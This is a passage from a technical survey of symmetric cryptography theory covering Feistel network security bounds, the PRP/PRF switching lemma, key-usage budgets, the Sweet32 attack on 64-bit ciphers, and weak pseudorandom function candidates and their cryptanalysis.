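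Hoang and Rogaway, in *On Generalized Feistel Networks*, proved a sharper bound of (2q/(r+1))·(4q/2^n)^r for the same number of rounds. In the example above, it gives about 2^(-49). Their proof is also simpler. They compare two runs of the network, one on the attacker's next input and one on a random input, and let both runs use the same random values wherever possible. If neither run repeats a relevant half-block from an earlier query, the two runs reach the same state within three rounds and remain identical, so the attacker's input has the same output as the random one. After ℓ earlier queries, three rounds fail to merge the runs with probability at most 4ℓ/2^n, and r attempts in a row all fail with probability at most (4ℓ/2^n)^r.

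This argument only covers forward queries that the attacker chooses in advance, and such security does not in general carry over to adaptive attackers. Naor and Reingold give the example of a random permutation that is its own inverse. It looks random to anyone who fixes the queries beforehand, but an adaptive attacker can query x, send the answer back and get x again. Hoang and Rogaway extend the argument to adaptive attackers by splitting a long Feistel network into two halves and applying a theorem of Maurer, Pietrzak and Renner. By that theorem, if two permutations with independent keys each resist queries fixed in advance, then applying the first and then the inverse of the second resists adaptive queries in both directions.

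Patarin needed far fewer rounds. He proved that five rounds withstand about 2^(5n/6) forward queries, and that six rounds withstand as many queries in both directions. Seven rounds withstand 2^(n(1−δ)) forward queries for any fixed δ > 0 and large enough n, and ten rounds withstand the same number in both directions. He later reduced the seven rounds to five and the ten to six. His proofs count how many choices of the round functions are consistent with a given list of answers, and it is hard to get concrete bounds from them. Hoang and Rogaway admitted in early versions of their paper that they could not, though Patarin has since supplied a bound for six rounds.

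For 128-bit blocks and random round functions, the number of queries needed to distinguish the network from a random permutation is then as follows, ignoring constants and the small loss δ:

| Rounds | Forward queries only | Forward and inverse queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2^32 | 3 |
| 4 | 2^32 | 2^32 |
| 5 | 2^64 | at least 2^32 |
| 6 or more | 2^64 | 2^64 |

### Round functions that are permutations

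Designers who want a pseudorandom function on n bits usually use a block cipher, since fast ones are easy to find. But a block cipher never maps two different inputs to the same output, so an attacker can tell it from a random function after about 2^(n/2) queries. If we simply add the attacker's distinguishing advantage to the security bound for the Feistel construction, we lose everything that the additional rounds gained.

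The remedy is to analyse the network directly with random permutations in the rounds. Guo and Zhang had proved that five such rounds withstand about 2^(2n/3) forward queries and that seven withstand the same number in both directions. Chakraborty and Saha (2025), in *Tweakable Permutation-based Luby-Rackoff Constructions*, raised both limits to the order of 2^n. For 64-bit permutations, this raises the limit from about 2^43 queries to nearly 2^64. In their proof, each query gives two XOR equations between hidden round outputs, and the number of solutions determines how likely the network is to produce the observed answers. They leave open how few block cipher calls can achieve this security.

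*Naor-Reingold goes Beyond-the-Birthday-Bound* (Chakraborti, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applies Naor and Reingold's idea here too, putting a fast hash function in front of a four-round network. The construction is again secure up to the order of 2^n queries, and it uses only three independent permutations.

### Public round functions

The distinguishing game so far assumes that the attacker cannot compute the round functions. If they are public, anyone can evaluate the whole network, so the game has to change. In the real world, the attacker can query both the network and each round function. In the ideal world, the attacker queries a random permutation, and a program called a simulator makes up the round functions' answers. The network is indifferentiable from a random permutation if some efficient simulator makes the two worlds indistinguishable. In most settings, a system that is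 secure with a random permutation then remains secure when the network replaces the permutation.

An attacker can evaluate the round functions one after another along the path of some input, and the simulator must make the result agree with the random permutation. To do this, the simulator looks for partly evaluated paths. When it finds one, it queries the permutation to learn where the path should end, then sets the answers of two neighbouring rounds so that the path ends there. This can create new partial paths, and the simulator fails if it needs to change an answer it has already given. More rounds give it more room to avoid such conflicts.

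Five rounds are not enough, because an attacker who can evaluate the round functions can find four inputs that, together with their outputs, satisfy a relation that is hard to satisfy for a random permutation. Paul (2025), in *Indifferentiability Analysis of Symmetric Key Ciphers*, recounts how the number of rounds proven sufficient has changed. Coron, Patarin and Seurin published a proof for six rounds in 2008, but three years later Holenstein, Künzler and Tessaro found a flaw in it and gave a proof for fourteen rounds instead. In 2015, two teams independently reduced the number to ten, and one of them, Dai and Steinberger, soon reached eight in *Indifferentiability of 8-Round Feistel Networks*. Paul's thesis contains the first proof for seven, which leaves only six rounds undecided. Mandal, Patarin and Seurin (2011), in *On the Public Indifferentiability and Correlation Intractability of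 the 6-Round Feistel Construction*, proved a weaker property for six rounds, in which the simulator sees every query the attacker makes to the permutation.

These theorems give little concrete assurance at ordinary block sizes. One term of the fourteen-round bound is 10^22·q^10/2^n, which for 128-bit blocks exceeds 500 at a single query. The bound in *Indifferentiability of 10-Round Feistel Networks* (Dai and Steinberger, 2015) is of order q^8/2^n and, ignoring its constant, reaches 1 at 256 queries. The proofs do rule out a general flaw in the structure that defeats every choice of round functions, such as the one exploited by an attack on five rounds.

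### Small domains

All the guarantees for secret round functions depend on n being large. This became a practical problem with format-preserving encryption, which turns a 16-digit card number into another 16-digit number. Hoang and Rogaway explain that payment-card rules require merchants to encrypt the card numbers they store, and that keeping the same format lets merchants do this without changing the database layout. A Feistel network is a natural choice, because its halves can be strings of decimal digits, with addition modulo 10 in place of XOR.

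With 16 digits, each half has 10^8 possible values, so the birthday bound is about 10,000 queries. With eleven rounds, Hoang and Rogaway's bound remains useful up to about 98,000 queries. If a merchant encrypts only six digits, each half has 1,000 possible values. The factor 4q/2^n becomes 4q/1,000, which reaches 1 at 250 queries, and beyond that no number of rounds makes the bound useful. Building the round functions from AES does not help, because the limit comes from the size of the halves.

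A small domain also lets an attacker query every input. Patarin points out that a Feistel network on bits always gives an even permutation, one that an even number of swaps can produce, if each half has at least two bits. Exactly half of all permutations are odd, so checking whether the permutation is even gives the attacker an advantage of 1/2, however many rounds the network has. This test takes about a million queries (2^20) for 20-bit inputs, but would need essentially all 2^128 inputs for 128-bit blocks.

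Splitting the block unequally can make a security bound useful for more queries. Suppose each round changes one bit of a 20-bit block and feeds the other 19 to the round function. Hoang and Rogaway's bound for this network can remain useful up to about 8,700 queries, compared with 256 for two 10-bit halves. However, the network is slower, since each additional power in the bound requires 80 more rounds.

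In March 2016, the American standards agency NIST approved two Feistel networks for format-preserving encryption, FF1 and FF3. Betül Durak and Serge Vaudenay then found an attack on FF3 for small domains. FF3 has eight rounds and takes a tweak, a public value that selects a different permutation for each context. It XORs the round number into the tweak, so an attacker who chooses two suitable tweaks can make the first four rounds under one tweak identical to the last four under the other. The attacker then needs to break only four rounds, which is feasible when the halves are short.

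NIST first tried to repair FF3, for instance by shortening the tweak so that attackers would control fewer bits. Its 2019 draft, *Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, replaced FF3 with a revision called FF3-1 and required larger domains, which the original standard had only recommended. NIST abandoned the repair in February 2025. Its second draft, announced in *Methods for Format-Preserving Encryption* (2025), drops FF3 altogether and keeps FF1 with an increased domain size.

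## Deciding how many queries one key may answer

A Feistel network turns functions into a permutation, but designers often start with a fast permutation, such as AES, and want to use it where a proof calls for a random function. In counter mode, for example, which is a common way to encrypt long messages, the sender applies the cipher to successive counter values and XORs the results with the message blocks. The receiver computes the same values and XORs them with the ciphertext to recover the message, so nobody inverts the cipher. *Revisiting the Indifferentiability of the Sum of Permutations* (Gunsing, Bhaumik and colleagues, 2023) points out that counter mode is secure for up to about 2^n blocks with a pseudorandom function on n bits, but only about 2^(n/2) with a pseudorandom permutation.

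The permutation does worse because it never repeats an output. If every block of the message is zero, the attacker sees the cipher's outputs directly. A random function would repeat an output with a probability of about 0.39 among 2^(n/2) outputs, so a longer run without repeats is stronger evidence of a permutation.

### The switching lemma

Repeats are the only thing that separates the two. The switching lemma makes this precise: a distinguisher that makes at most q queries can tell a random permutation on n bits from a random function with an advantage of at most

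q(q − 1)/2^(n+1)

The lemma limits only the number of queries, so it holds even for a distinguisher with unlimited computing time. To prove it, we run the two games side by side with the same random draws:

1. When a new input arrives, both games draw the same random n-bit string y.
2. If y has not been an answer before, both games return it.
3. If y has been an answer before, the function game returns it anyway. The permutation game draws again from the unused strings. Both games set a flag called "bad".

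After the second draw, each new answer is equally likely to be any unused string, so the permutation game behaves exactly like a random permutation. The distinguisher sees the same answers in both games until the flag is set. Runs in which the flag is never set therefore contribute equally to the probability of outputting 1 in each game, and the advantage is at most the probability that the flag is set. At the i-th new query, at most i − 1 strings have been used, so y matches one of them with probability at most (i − 1)/2^n. Summing over q queries gives the bound.

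For a real block cipher, the bound also includes the distinguisher's advantage in telling the cipher from a random permutation. In Bellare and Rogaway's conjecture for AES, the query-dependent part of this advantage is about q/2^128. For 2^40 queries that is 2^(-88), while the switching lemma contributes 2^(-49). Almost all of the loss comes from treating a permutation as a function, not from any weakness of AES.

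The bound is also close to the best possible. An attacker can query q different inputs and answer "function" if any output repeats. With q = 2^(n/2), this attack achieves an advantage of about 0.39, compared with the lemma's upper bound of 0.5.

### The flaw in the usual proof

An older proof looks simpler. A random permutation seems to behave exactly like a random function that happens not to repeat an output, so the distinguisher should output 1 with the same probability for a permutation as for a function, given that the function produced no repeats. The bound then follows in a few lines.

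In *Programming Language Techniques for Cryptographic Proofs*, Barthe, Grégoire and Zanella Béguelin (2010) trace this argument to a 1989 paper by Impagliazzo and Rudich, and credit Bellare and Rogaway with finding the error. The two probabilities need not be equal. In *Formal Certification of Game-Based Cryptographic Proofs*, Zanella Béguelin (2010) gives their counterexample, which uses one-bit inputs and outputs. The distinguisher queries 0. If the answer is 0, it stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it queries 1 and outputs the answer.

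With a random permutation, the distinguisher outputs 1 only if the first answer is 0, which has probability 1/2. With a random function, there are three possible runs:

| Answers | Probability | Output | Repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then stop | 1/2 | 1 | no |
| 1, then 0 | 1/4 | 0 | no |
| 1, then 1 | 1/4 | 1 | yes |

The runs without a repeat have total probability 3/4, and the distinguisher outputs 1 in two thirds of them, not half. A run that stops after one query cannot produce a repeat, so discarding the runs with repeats makes short runs more common than they should be.

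The lemma still holds. This distinguisher outputs 1 with probability 3/4 for a function and 1/2 for a permutation, so its advantage is 1/4, within the two-query bound of 1/2. The proof with the flag avoids the error because it uses no conditional probabilities. It compares the probability that the distinguisher outputs 1 *and* the flag is never set, which here is 1/2 in both games. Bellare and Rogaway turned this into a general method in *The Security of Triple Encryption and a Framework for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs*. They write each game as a program and call two games "identical until bad" if their code differs only after the flag is set. Anyone can check this by reading the two programs, without reasoning about probabilities.

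The older argument also becomes valid if the distinguisher always makes exactly q different queries and ignores the answers it doesn't need. In the example, both probabilities are then 1/2.

Zanella Béguelin checked the game-based proof with the proof assistant Coq in about 100 lines. An earlier Coq proof by other researchers covered only distinguishers that fix all their queries in advance. That restriction excludes the counterexample, and therefore the case in which the original proof went wrong.

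### Setting a budget

The lemma gives a simple procedure for deciding when to change keys:

1. Choose the largest advantage ε that is tolerable.
2. Solve q²/2^(n+1) = ε for q, which gives q = √(ε·2^(n+1)).
3. Multiply by the block length, n/8 bytes, to get an amount of data.
4. Change the key before it has encrypted that much.

With 128-bit blocks, 2^40 queries give an advantage of 2^(-49), or about one in 560 trillion. With 64-bit blocks, 2^32 queries already bring the bound to one half. In bytes, the budgets are:

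| Tolerable advantage | 64-bit blocks | 128-bit blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 34 GB | 295 exabytes |
| 2^(-20) | 47 MB | 408 petabytes |
| 2^(-32) | 740 kB | 6.4 petabytes |
| 2^(-49) | 2 kB | 17.6 terabytes |

The key length does not appear in the formula, so a longer key does not buy a larger budget.

If an attacker can watch many keys, limiting the risk from each key is not enough, because the risks add up. A key that encrypts 2^r blocks contributes about 2^(2r−n−1), so encrypting T blocks under T/2^r keys gives a total risk of about T·2^(r−n−1). Halving the data per key therefore halves the total risk for the same traffic. With 64-bit blocks and a new key every megabyte, two parties can exchange about a petabyte before the total reaches one half.

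The same arithmetic applies to other values that must not repeat. GCM, a widely used mode that adds authentication to counter mode, needs a fresh 96-bit value called a nonce for each message. NIST's 2007 standard for GCM allows at most 2^32 messages per key if the sender picks nonces at random. At that limit, the birthday formula gives a chance of about 2^(-33) that a nonce has repeated.

The lemma assumes that the attacker can remember every answer, but many attackers can't at the data volumes that matter for AES. The online notes *PRP/PRF Switching Lemma* give a version for an attacker who watches a stream of outputs with only S bits of memory. This attacker's advantage is at most on the order of √(Sq/2^n). With a terabyte of memory (about 2^43 bits) and 2^64 outputs of 128 bits, this bound is about 2^(-10), ignoring constants, while the ordinary lemma gives one half. For small q, the ordinary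 lemma gives the smaller bound.

### Sweet32

In *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers*, Bhargavan and Leurent (2016) used the birthday bound on 64-bit ciphers to steal passwords and login cookies, in an attack they called Sweet32. Practitioners had for years treated the bound as a theoretical concern.

The Sweet32 attack targeted two ciphers with 64-bit blocks, Triple DES and Blowfish. Triple DES, which applies DES three times with different keys, was still available on about 87% of secure web servers, and 1–2% of secure web connections used it. Blowfish was the default cipher of OpenVPN, a popular program for private network tunnels. Bellare and Rogaway proved, in a model that treats DES as an ideal cipher, that an attacker needs about 2^78 queries to have an even chance of telling triple encryption from a random permutation. Sweet32 needs only about 2^37 blocks because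 it exploits the block length rather than a weakness in the cipher's design.

Both targets used cipher block chaining (CBC), which XORs each message block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it:

c_i = E_K(m_i XOR c_(i−1))

Suppose two ciphertext blocks c_i and c_j are equal. Since E_K is a permutation, its inputs must also have been equal, so m_i XOR m_j = c_(i−1) XOR c_(j−1). The attacker can see the right-hand side, so an attacker who knows m_j can compute m_i. A pseudorandom function would be no better than a permutation here, because the inputs look random and repeat at the birthday rate in either case.

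To exploit this, an attacker needs a secret that the victim sends repeatedly next to text the attacker knows. Once a user has logged in to a site, the web browser attaches the same cookie or password to every request to that site, even when a script on another site triggers the request. Bhargavan and Leurent assumed that the victim visits a page with the attacker's script on it, and that the attacker can record the victim's encrypted traffic. The script sends millions of requests, and the attacker then sorts the recorded blocks to find equal ones.

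Each request was 4 kB long, or 512 blocks, and two of those blocks held the 16-byte secret. About one collision in 128 involves either secret block. After the attacker has found one of them, about one collision in 256 involves the other, so the attack needs 384 collisions on average. Bhargavan and Leurent estimated that this would take 785 GB of traffic. Requests of 512 bytes would have cut this to 280 GB, but the attack would have needed more of them, and the number of requests limited its speed.

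| | OpenVPN with Blowfish | Web connection with Triple DES |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | 2,900 | 1,500 |
| First collision | 30 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Predicted time | 19 hours | 38 hours |
| Actual time | 18.6 hours | 30.5 hours |
| Traffic captured | 705 GB | 610 GB |
| Recovered | 16-byte login token | 16-byte cookie |

Sorting the data took about four more hours. When the web attack ran for 65 hours and used 1.3 TB of data, a single known block was enough to recover 492 of the 510 blocks in a request. Each collision gives the XOR of two blocks, so one known block reveals a second, which reveals a third, and so on.

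The web attack ran against an old Microsoft server, which kept one connection open under one key for as long as the browser used it. Many servers close a connection after 100 requests. Bhargavan and Leurent tested 11,483 servers of popular sites and found 72 (0.6%) that chose Triple DES with a modern browser and accepted at least 800,000 requests on one connection. Those 72 included servers of banks and shops.

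Changing keys helps only if it happens early enough. In its other mode, OpenVPN changed keys every hour, which at the experiment's speed meant slightly more than 2^32 blocks per key. The attack would still have worked in about 32 days. Bhargavan and Leurent criticise a 2014 ISO document that called a block cipher safe as long as the key is changed within 2^(n/2) blocks. A key used up to that limit still has a 39% chance of producing a collision.

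OpenVPN's developers confirmed that its default cipher was affected. According to Bhargavan and Leurent's website, *Sweet32* (2016), they added a warning for 64-bit ciphers and planned to change keys every 64 MB. By the lemma, that limit keeps the advantage per key below about one in 500,000. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, decided to disable Triple DES by default in its next major version. About 1% of connections still depended on Triple DES, so browser makers could not just remove it, and Mozilla added data limits instead.

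In 2017, NIST limited Triple DES to 2^20 blocks per key, or about 8 MB. It also planned to ban Triple DES from the main internet protocols, and since the end of 2023 it has not allowed the cipher for encrypting new data.

### Getting past the birthday bound

A designer who has only a permutation can still build a function that lasts for more than 2^(n/2) queries. One way is to XOR two permutations with independent keys:

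F(x) = E_K1(x) XOR E_K2(x)

The XOR of the two permutations, F, can repeat an output even though neither permutation does. Patarin proved that F looks like a random function up to the order of 2^n queries. An attacker who queries all 2^n inputs can tell the difference, because each permutation outputs every n-bit string exactly once, so the XOR of all the values of F is always zero. A single key is enough if we reserve one input bit and XOR the cipher's outputs for x0 and x1. These outputs are never equal, so the function never returns zero, but an attacker needs about 2^n queries to notice.

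The construction needs two cipher calls per block. Tetsu Iwata's encryption mode CENC, which Bhargavan and Leurent recommend where a 64-bit cipher is unavoidable, needs fewer. It XORs one cipher output with several others, so w + 1 calls yield w blocks. The proven query limit is lower if the permutations are public. Gunsing and colleagues showed that the XOR of two public permutations can stand in for a random function up to about 2^(2n/3) queries.

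A second way is to keep only m of each output's n bits. Each shortened value then comes from 2^(n−m) different outputs, so values repeat almost as often as they would in a random function. Among q shortened outputs, the permutation still produces about q²/2^(n+1) fewer matching pairs than a random function would, but the number of matching pairs also varies by chance, by about q/2^((m+1)/2). The deficit becomes detectable only once q reaches about 2^(n−m/2).

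Discarding half of each AES output raises the limit from 2^64 queries to 2^96. Truncation then needs as many AES calls per byte of output as the XOR construction, which stays secure for more queries, but truncation needs only one key and one call per answer. The encryption mode AES-GCM-SIV uses truncation to derive fresh keys for each nonce, where short outputs are enough.

The third remedy is to use a larger block. With 256-bit blocks, the lemma gives an advantage of only 2^(-129) after 2^64 queries. Unlike the other two remedies, a larger block also helps modes such as CBC. Chakraborty and Saha's Feistel networks build such a cipher from 128-bit permutations, but a dedicated design is faster. Rijndael, the cipher from which NIST took AES, always had a version with 256-bit blocks, but the AES standard left it out. In December 2024, NIST proposed to standardise it.

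## Choosing a function that is secure only on random inputs

A query budget limits how many outputs an attacker sees under one key. Some protocols also control the function's inputs. If the honest parties draw every input at random, the function only has to look random on random inputs, and a much simpler function may be secure enough.

A weak pseudorandom function is a keyed function that no efficient distinguisher can tell from a random function when it sees only pairs (x, F_K(x)) for uniformly random x. The distinguishing game is the same as before, except that the distinguisher receives the inputs instead of choosing them.

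Security on random inputs is much weaker than security on chosen inputs. For example, take a pseudorandom function whose outputs are as long as its key, and change it to return the key on the all-zero input. The all-zero input appears among 2^40 random 128-bit inputs with probability at most 2^(-88), so the altered function is still a weak pseudorandom function. But an attacker who can choose inputs gets the key with one query.

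### Queries chosen in advance

A non-adaptive attacker chooses its inputs but has to submit them all before seeing any answer. It can still break the function that returns its key at zero. Naor and Reingold, in *From Unpredictability to Indistinguishability*, alter F_K so that it returns K at the input F_K(0). An adaptive attacker queries 0, submits the answer as its next query, and receives K. A non-adaptive attacker would have to guess F_K(0) in advance.

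Non-adaptive security is enough for counter mode, where the inputs are fixed before anyone sees an answer. For uses that need adaptive security, combining two non-adaptively secure functions with independent keys does not always work. Krzysztof Pietrzak proved in 2005 that, under a standard assumption from public-key cryptography, there are two functions that each resist every efficient non-adaptive attacker, yet three adaptive queries to the XOR of their answers reveal the key. He proved a similar result for applying one function after the other. These results don't contradict the theorem of Maurer, Pietrzak and Renner from the section on Feistel networks, which requires each part to resist non-adaptive attackers with unlimited computing time.

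In 2012, Itay Berman and Iftach Haitner found a simple conversion that does work. Like Levin's remedy for long inputs, it applies a secret hash function h before the non-adaptively secure function F, so that F's input is always one of T possible values. If an adaptive attacker could break F(h(x)), a non-adaptive attacker could break F by querying all T values in advance, picking h itself, and answering the adaptive attacker's queries from its list. As in Levin's version, collisions in h must be unlikely. To keep their probability below 2^(-20) for 2^30 queries, T has to be 2^79, so F must withstand a non-adaptive attacker who makes 2^79 queries.

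### Prediction and learning

Learning theorists study almost the same game. A learner receives examples (x, f(x)) of an unknown function f from a known class and has to predict f at new inputs. A learner with unlimited time could do this for any keyed function by exhaustive key search, so learning theorists ask what an efficient learner can do.

Just as a good predictor can serve as a distinguisher, a distinguisher can serve as a predictor if the function has one-bit answers. Suppose a distinguisher D reads q random examples and outputs 1 with probability higher by a in the real world than in the random world. We can use it to predict the answer at a new random input x:

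1. Pick a position i between 1 and q at random, and fill the positions before i with real examples.
2. Put x at position i, with a random bit b as its answer. Fill the later positions with random inputs and random bits.
3. Run D on the list. If it outputs 1, predict b, and otherwise predict the opposite bit.

Changing a fully random list into a fully real one, one position at a time, raises D's probability of outputting 1 by a in total, or by a/q per position on average. A short calculation then shows that the prediction is right with probability 1/2 + a/q. So a one-bit function is a weak pseudorandom function exactly when no efficient learner, averaged over keys, can predict its answers at random inputs noticeably better than a coin toss. The same holds for a full pseudorandom function, except that the learner chooses both its queries and the input at which it predicts.

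Learning theorists usually require a learner to succeed on every function in the class, so a class can be hard to learn because of a few difficult members. The security of a weak pseudorandom function is averaged over keys, so a class that contains one is hard to learn from random examples even when the target is a typical member.

With longer answers, a function can be unpredictable without being pseudorandom. If F is a pseudorandom function with long outputs, the function that returns x followed by F_K(x) is just as hard to predict as F, but a distinguisher recognises it at once because each answer begins with the query. Naor and Reingold turn any unpredictable function f into a pseudorandom one with one-bit answers. They include a random string r in the key and return the inner product of f(x) and r, which is the XOR of the bits of f(x) at the positions where r has a 1. If an attacker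 distinguishes the result from random with advantage ε after q queries, another attacker can predict a whole answer of f with probability on the order of (ε/q)².

The string r has to stay secret, which surprised Naor and Reingold because r can be public in other uses of this technique. They construct an unpredictable function f for which the inner product of f(x) and x is always zero. An attacker who knows r can query r and always gets 0. r can be public if the attacker has to distinguish the answer at a random input.

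### What each protocol needs

To encrypt a message m with a weak pseudorandom function, the sender draws a random r and sends r together with F_K(r) XOR m. An attacker may choose the messages but not r, so every input to F_K is random. If we replace F_K with a random function, its output hides m perfectly unless the same r occurs again. With 2^40 messages and 128-bit values of r, a given message shares its r with another message with probability at most 2^(-88).

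The scheme can fail if the attacker can also ask for decryptions, because the attacker then picks r. If the scheme uses the function that returns its key at zero, an attacker could submit r = 0 and an all-zero ciphertext, and the receiver would decrypt it to the key K.

Naor and Reingold worked out what the standard protocols require. In the identification protocol, the verifier sends a random challenge r, and the other party returns F_K(r) to prove that it knows the key.

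| Task | Attacker's power | What the function must be |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Chooses messages | Pseudorandom on random inputs |
| Encryption | Also requests decryptions before seeing the target | Pseudorandom at a random input, after chosen queries |
| Identification | Only eavesdrops | Unpredictable at a random input, after random examples |
| Identification | Also poses as the verifier | Unpredictable at a random input, after chosen queries |
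| Authentication | Chooses messages and tries to forge a tag on a new one | Unpredictable at a chosen input, after chosen queries |

A function designed for identification can therefore also provide encryption if the inner-product step is added. Export regulations in 1998 treated authentication and encryption differently, and Naor and Reingold saw their result as support for Ronald Rivest's argument against that distinction.

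### Candidates with a secret matrix

Designers look for weak pseudorandom functions that are simpler than any known full one. Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton proposed an early candidate whose key is two disjoint sets of input positions. Its answer is the XOR of all the bits in the first set and the majority bit of the second. They thought that breaking it on random inputs would take "profoundly" new ideas when the sets have size log n. An attacker who can choose the inputs can easily break it by flipping one bit at a time. Flipping a bit in the first set always changes the answer, flipping one in the second sometimes does, and flipping any other bit never does.

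In *Candidate Weak Pseudorandom Functions in AC0 ◦ MOD2*, Akavia, Bogdanov and colleagues proposed functions of the form g(Ax), where the key A is a random square matrix of bits, Ax is computed modulo 2, and g is public. Their g applies the TRIBES function to all but the last bit of Ax, splitting these bits into short blocks and returning 1 if some block contains only ones. With 89 blocks of seven bits, TRIBES returns 1 about half the time. To remove any remaining bias, g then XORs the last bit of Ax into the result.

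Each part blocks a known attack. If g were close to a polynomial of low degree, an attacker could find the polynomial's coefficients by solving linear equations. Akavia and colleagues proved that TRIBES is not close to any such polynomial. The secret matrix prevents an attacker from preparing in advance a manageable list of functions that is likely to include one resembling the target.

However, the function still agrees with some XOR of input bits slightly more than half the time, and the key determines which bits. In the example with 89 blocks, XORing the last bit of Ax with any one of its other bits matches the function's output on about 50.4% of inputs. An attacker who can choose queries can find such an XOR efficiently. Finding it from random examples is an instance of learning parity with noise (LPN), the problem of recovering a secret XOR of input bits from examples whose answers are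 sometimes wrong. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for LPN, but one would break the candidate. Akavia and colleagues could not prove the converse, that breaking the candidate would solve LPN.

Boneh, Ishai and colleagues recount in *Exploring Crypto Dark Matter* that Bogdanov and Rosen later found an attack that uses only random inputs. There are two polynomials p and q of degree on the order of log n such that F(x)·q(x) = p(x) for every x. Each example gives one linear equation in the coefficients of p and q, so an attacker can solve for them in time n^(O(log n)), which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. The attack can still take a lot of computation in practice, since for 512-bit inputs even a single polynomial of degree 10 has about 2^68 coefficients.

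In *Strong Pseudorandom Functions in AC0[2] in the Bounded-Query Setting* (2025), Ball, Ducros and colleagues modified the candidate to resist chosen queries too. They XOR a secret string into Ax, divide the result into many parts, and XOR together the TRIBES values of all the parts. The final XOR multiplies the correlations of the parts, so no XOR of input bits remains a useful approximation. Ball and colleagues suggest that a version of their function could withstand 2^128 steps of computation if the attacker makes at most 2^30 queries. Its matrix has 16,384 rows and columns, so the key would take about 34 megabytes without further compression.

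### Mixing arithmetic modulo 2 and modulo 3

Boneh and colleagues replaced TRIBES with something simpler. Their function computes Ax modulo 2, counts the ones in the result, and returns the count modulo 3. If Ax = 11011, the answer is 4 mod 3, or 1. Either step alone would be easy to break, because the first is linear modulo 2 and the second is linear modulo 3. The count modulo 3 is far from every low-degree polynomial modulo 2, and the combination seems to have no structure that helps an attacker who sees only random inputs. Boneh and colleagues conjecture that breaking the function takes exponential time. For 128-bit security, they propose a 256-by-256 matrix, or 384-by-384 to be cautious.

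The function suits computations in which several servers each hold a share of the key and a share of the input, so that no server knows either. The servers can do the linear steps on their own shares and only need to communicate when they switch from modulo 2 to modulo 3. Three servers using the smaller matrix need two rounds of communication and about 3,800 bits to evaluate the function, compared with 40 rounds and about 16,000 bits for AES.

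Chosen queries break the function even if the attacker chooses them all in advance. If we represent the bits 0 and 1 as 1 and −1, XOR becomes multiplication, so each bit of Ax is a product of input bits. The function's output is then a polynomial modulo 3 with one term for each row of A, plus a constant. An attacker can fix all but ten of the input bits, query all 1,024 settings of those ten, and compute the 1,024 coefficients of the polynomial in the ten remaining variables. With a 256-row matrix, at most 257 coefficients are non-zero. For a random function, about 683 are, because each is non-zero with probability 2/3. Random examples do not allow this attack, because they almost never include many inputs that differ in only a few positions.

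Boneh and colleagues also proposed an alternative whose key is a single string k. The function counts the positions where k and the input x both have a 1. It returns 0 if the count leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 6, and 1 otherwise. Cheon, Cho and colleagues (2021), in *Adventures in Crypto Dark Matter*, found that when the function returns 0, the input bits at the positions where k has a 1 are slightly biased. The bias shrinks by a factor of about 0.87 for each additional 1 in the key. A random 384-bit key has about 192 ones, so the bias is about 2^(-40), and an attacker can detect it by averaging the input bits over about 2^80 examples. To repair the function, Cheon and colleagues use keys with 310 ones, which raises the number of examples needed to about 2^129.

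Cheon and colleagues also attacked a compressed version of the matrix candidate. Boneh and colleagues had suggested that A could be circulant, meaning that each row is the previous row shifted by one place, so that a 256-by-256 key needs only 256 bits instead of 65,536. They expected this to make little difference to security. But every column of a circulant matrix contains the same number of ones. If that number is odd, the XOR of all the bits of Ax equals the XOR of all the bits of x, so the attacker knows whether the number of ones in Ax is even or odd. Given that parity, the count modulo 3 is biased by about 2^(-53) for a 256-bit input. To fix this, Cheon and colleagues propose building half the rows from one secret string and half from another.

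Neither attack threatens a typical application, which would never reveal 2^80 answers. But later designs in this family have also had problems. Manterola Ayala and Raddum, in *Zeroed Out*, studied functions proposed in 2024 and found that some parameter sets meant to give one-to-one functions do not, which they used to recover the key efficiently. Hu, Leander and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Two Alternating Moduli Weak PRFs*, exploited the structure of cyclic matrices, among other techniques, and concluded that the original security arguments need significant refinement. A designer who can accommodate the longer key should therefore prefer a fully random matrix, although its security is still conjectural.

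### Turning a weak function into a full one

Any weak pseudorandom function W can be turned into a full one, because W yields a one-way function, which yields a pseudorandom generator that can be used in the tree construction. Naor and Reingold found a much more efficient construction. It uses a pseudorandom synthesizer, which is a function S of two strings such that, when a_1, …, a_q and b_1, …, b_q are drawn independently at random, the q² values S(a_i, b_j) together look random.

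If W has keys, inputs and outputs of the same length, S(a, b) = W_a(b) is a synthesizer. The q² values form a grid in which each row contains one key's outputs on the same q random inputs. Replacing the rows with random strings one at a time changes any efficient attacker's success by at most ε per row, where ε bounds the advantage against W. There is also a small loss in case two of the inputs coincide.

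To build a full pseudorandom function on n-bit inputs, where n is a power of two:

1. Let the key consist of two random strings for each input position, one for the bit 0 and one for the bit 1.
2. Given an input, select one string for each position according to its bit.
3. Apply S to neighbouring pairs of strings, which halves the number of strings, and repeat until only one is left.

For 128-bit inputs, the key contains 256 strings, and an evaluation takes 127 calls to W in seven levels. The calls within a level do not depend on each other. The attacker can choose which strings the function combines, but not the strings themselves, so W still receives keys and inputs that look random. To prove this, we split the input in half and replace the functions that process the two halves with random functions. The last call to S then combines one random string from each half, as in the definition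 of a synthesizer. Repeating the argument at every level bounds the total loss by 127 times the attacker's advantage against S.

Boneh and colleagues suggest avoiding most of these calls by encoding the input before applying their mod-2/mod-3 function. The encoding is public and spreads every input over a longer string, so an attacker can no longer query many strings that differ in only a few positions. To encode an input, they multiply it by a public matrix modulo 3 and write the result in binary. Multiplying modulo 2 would not help, because the product of the public matrix and A is just another secret matrix. A single call to the weak function then gives a candidate for a full pseudorandom function, but unlike the synthesizer construction, it has not been proven secure under the assumption that the weak function is secure.

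## Computing the function in few parallel steps

On a 128-bit input, the tree construction makes 128 generator calls in sequence, and the synthesizer construction makes its calls in seven levels. Two algebraic functions with security proofs need only a fixed number of parallel steps, however long the input is.

A circuit is a network of gates that each compute a simple function of their input bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates at the same level can work in parallel, so with enough hardware the depth determines how long one evaluation takes. Depth matters in equipment that encrypts network traffic, for example, because every message has to wait for the function's output.

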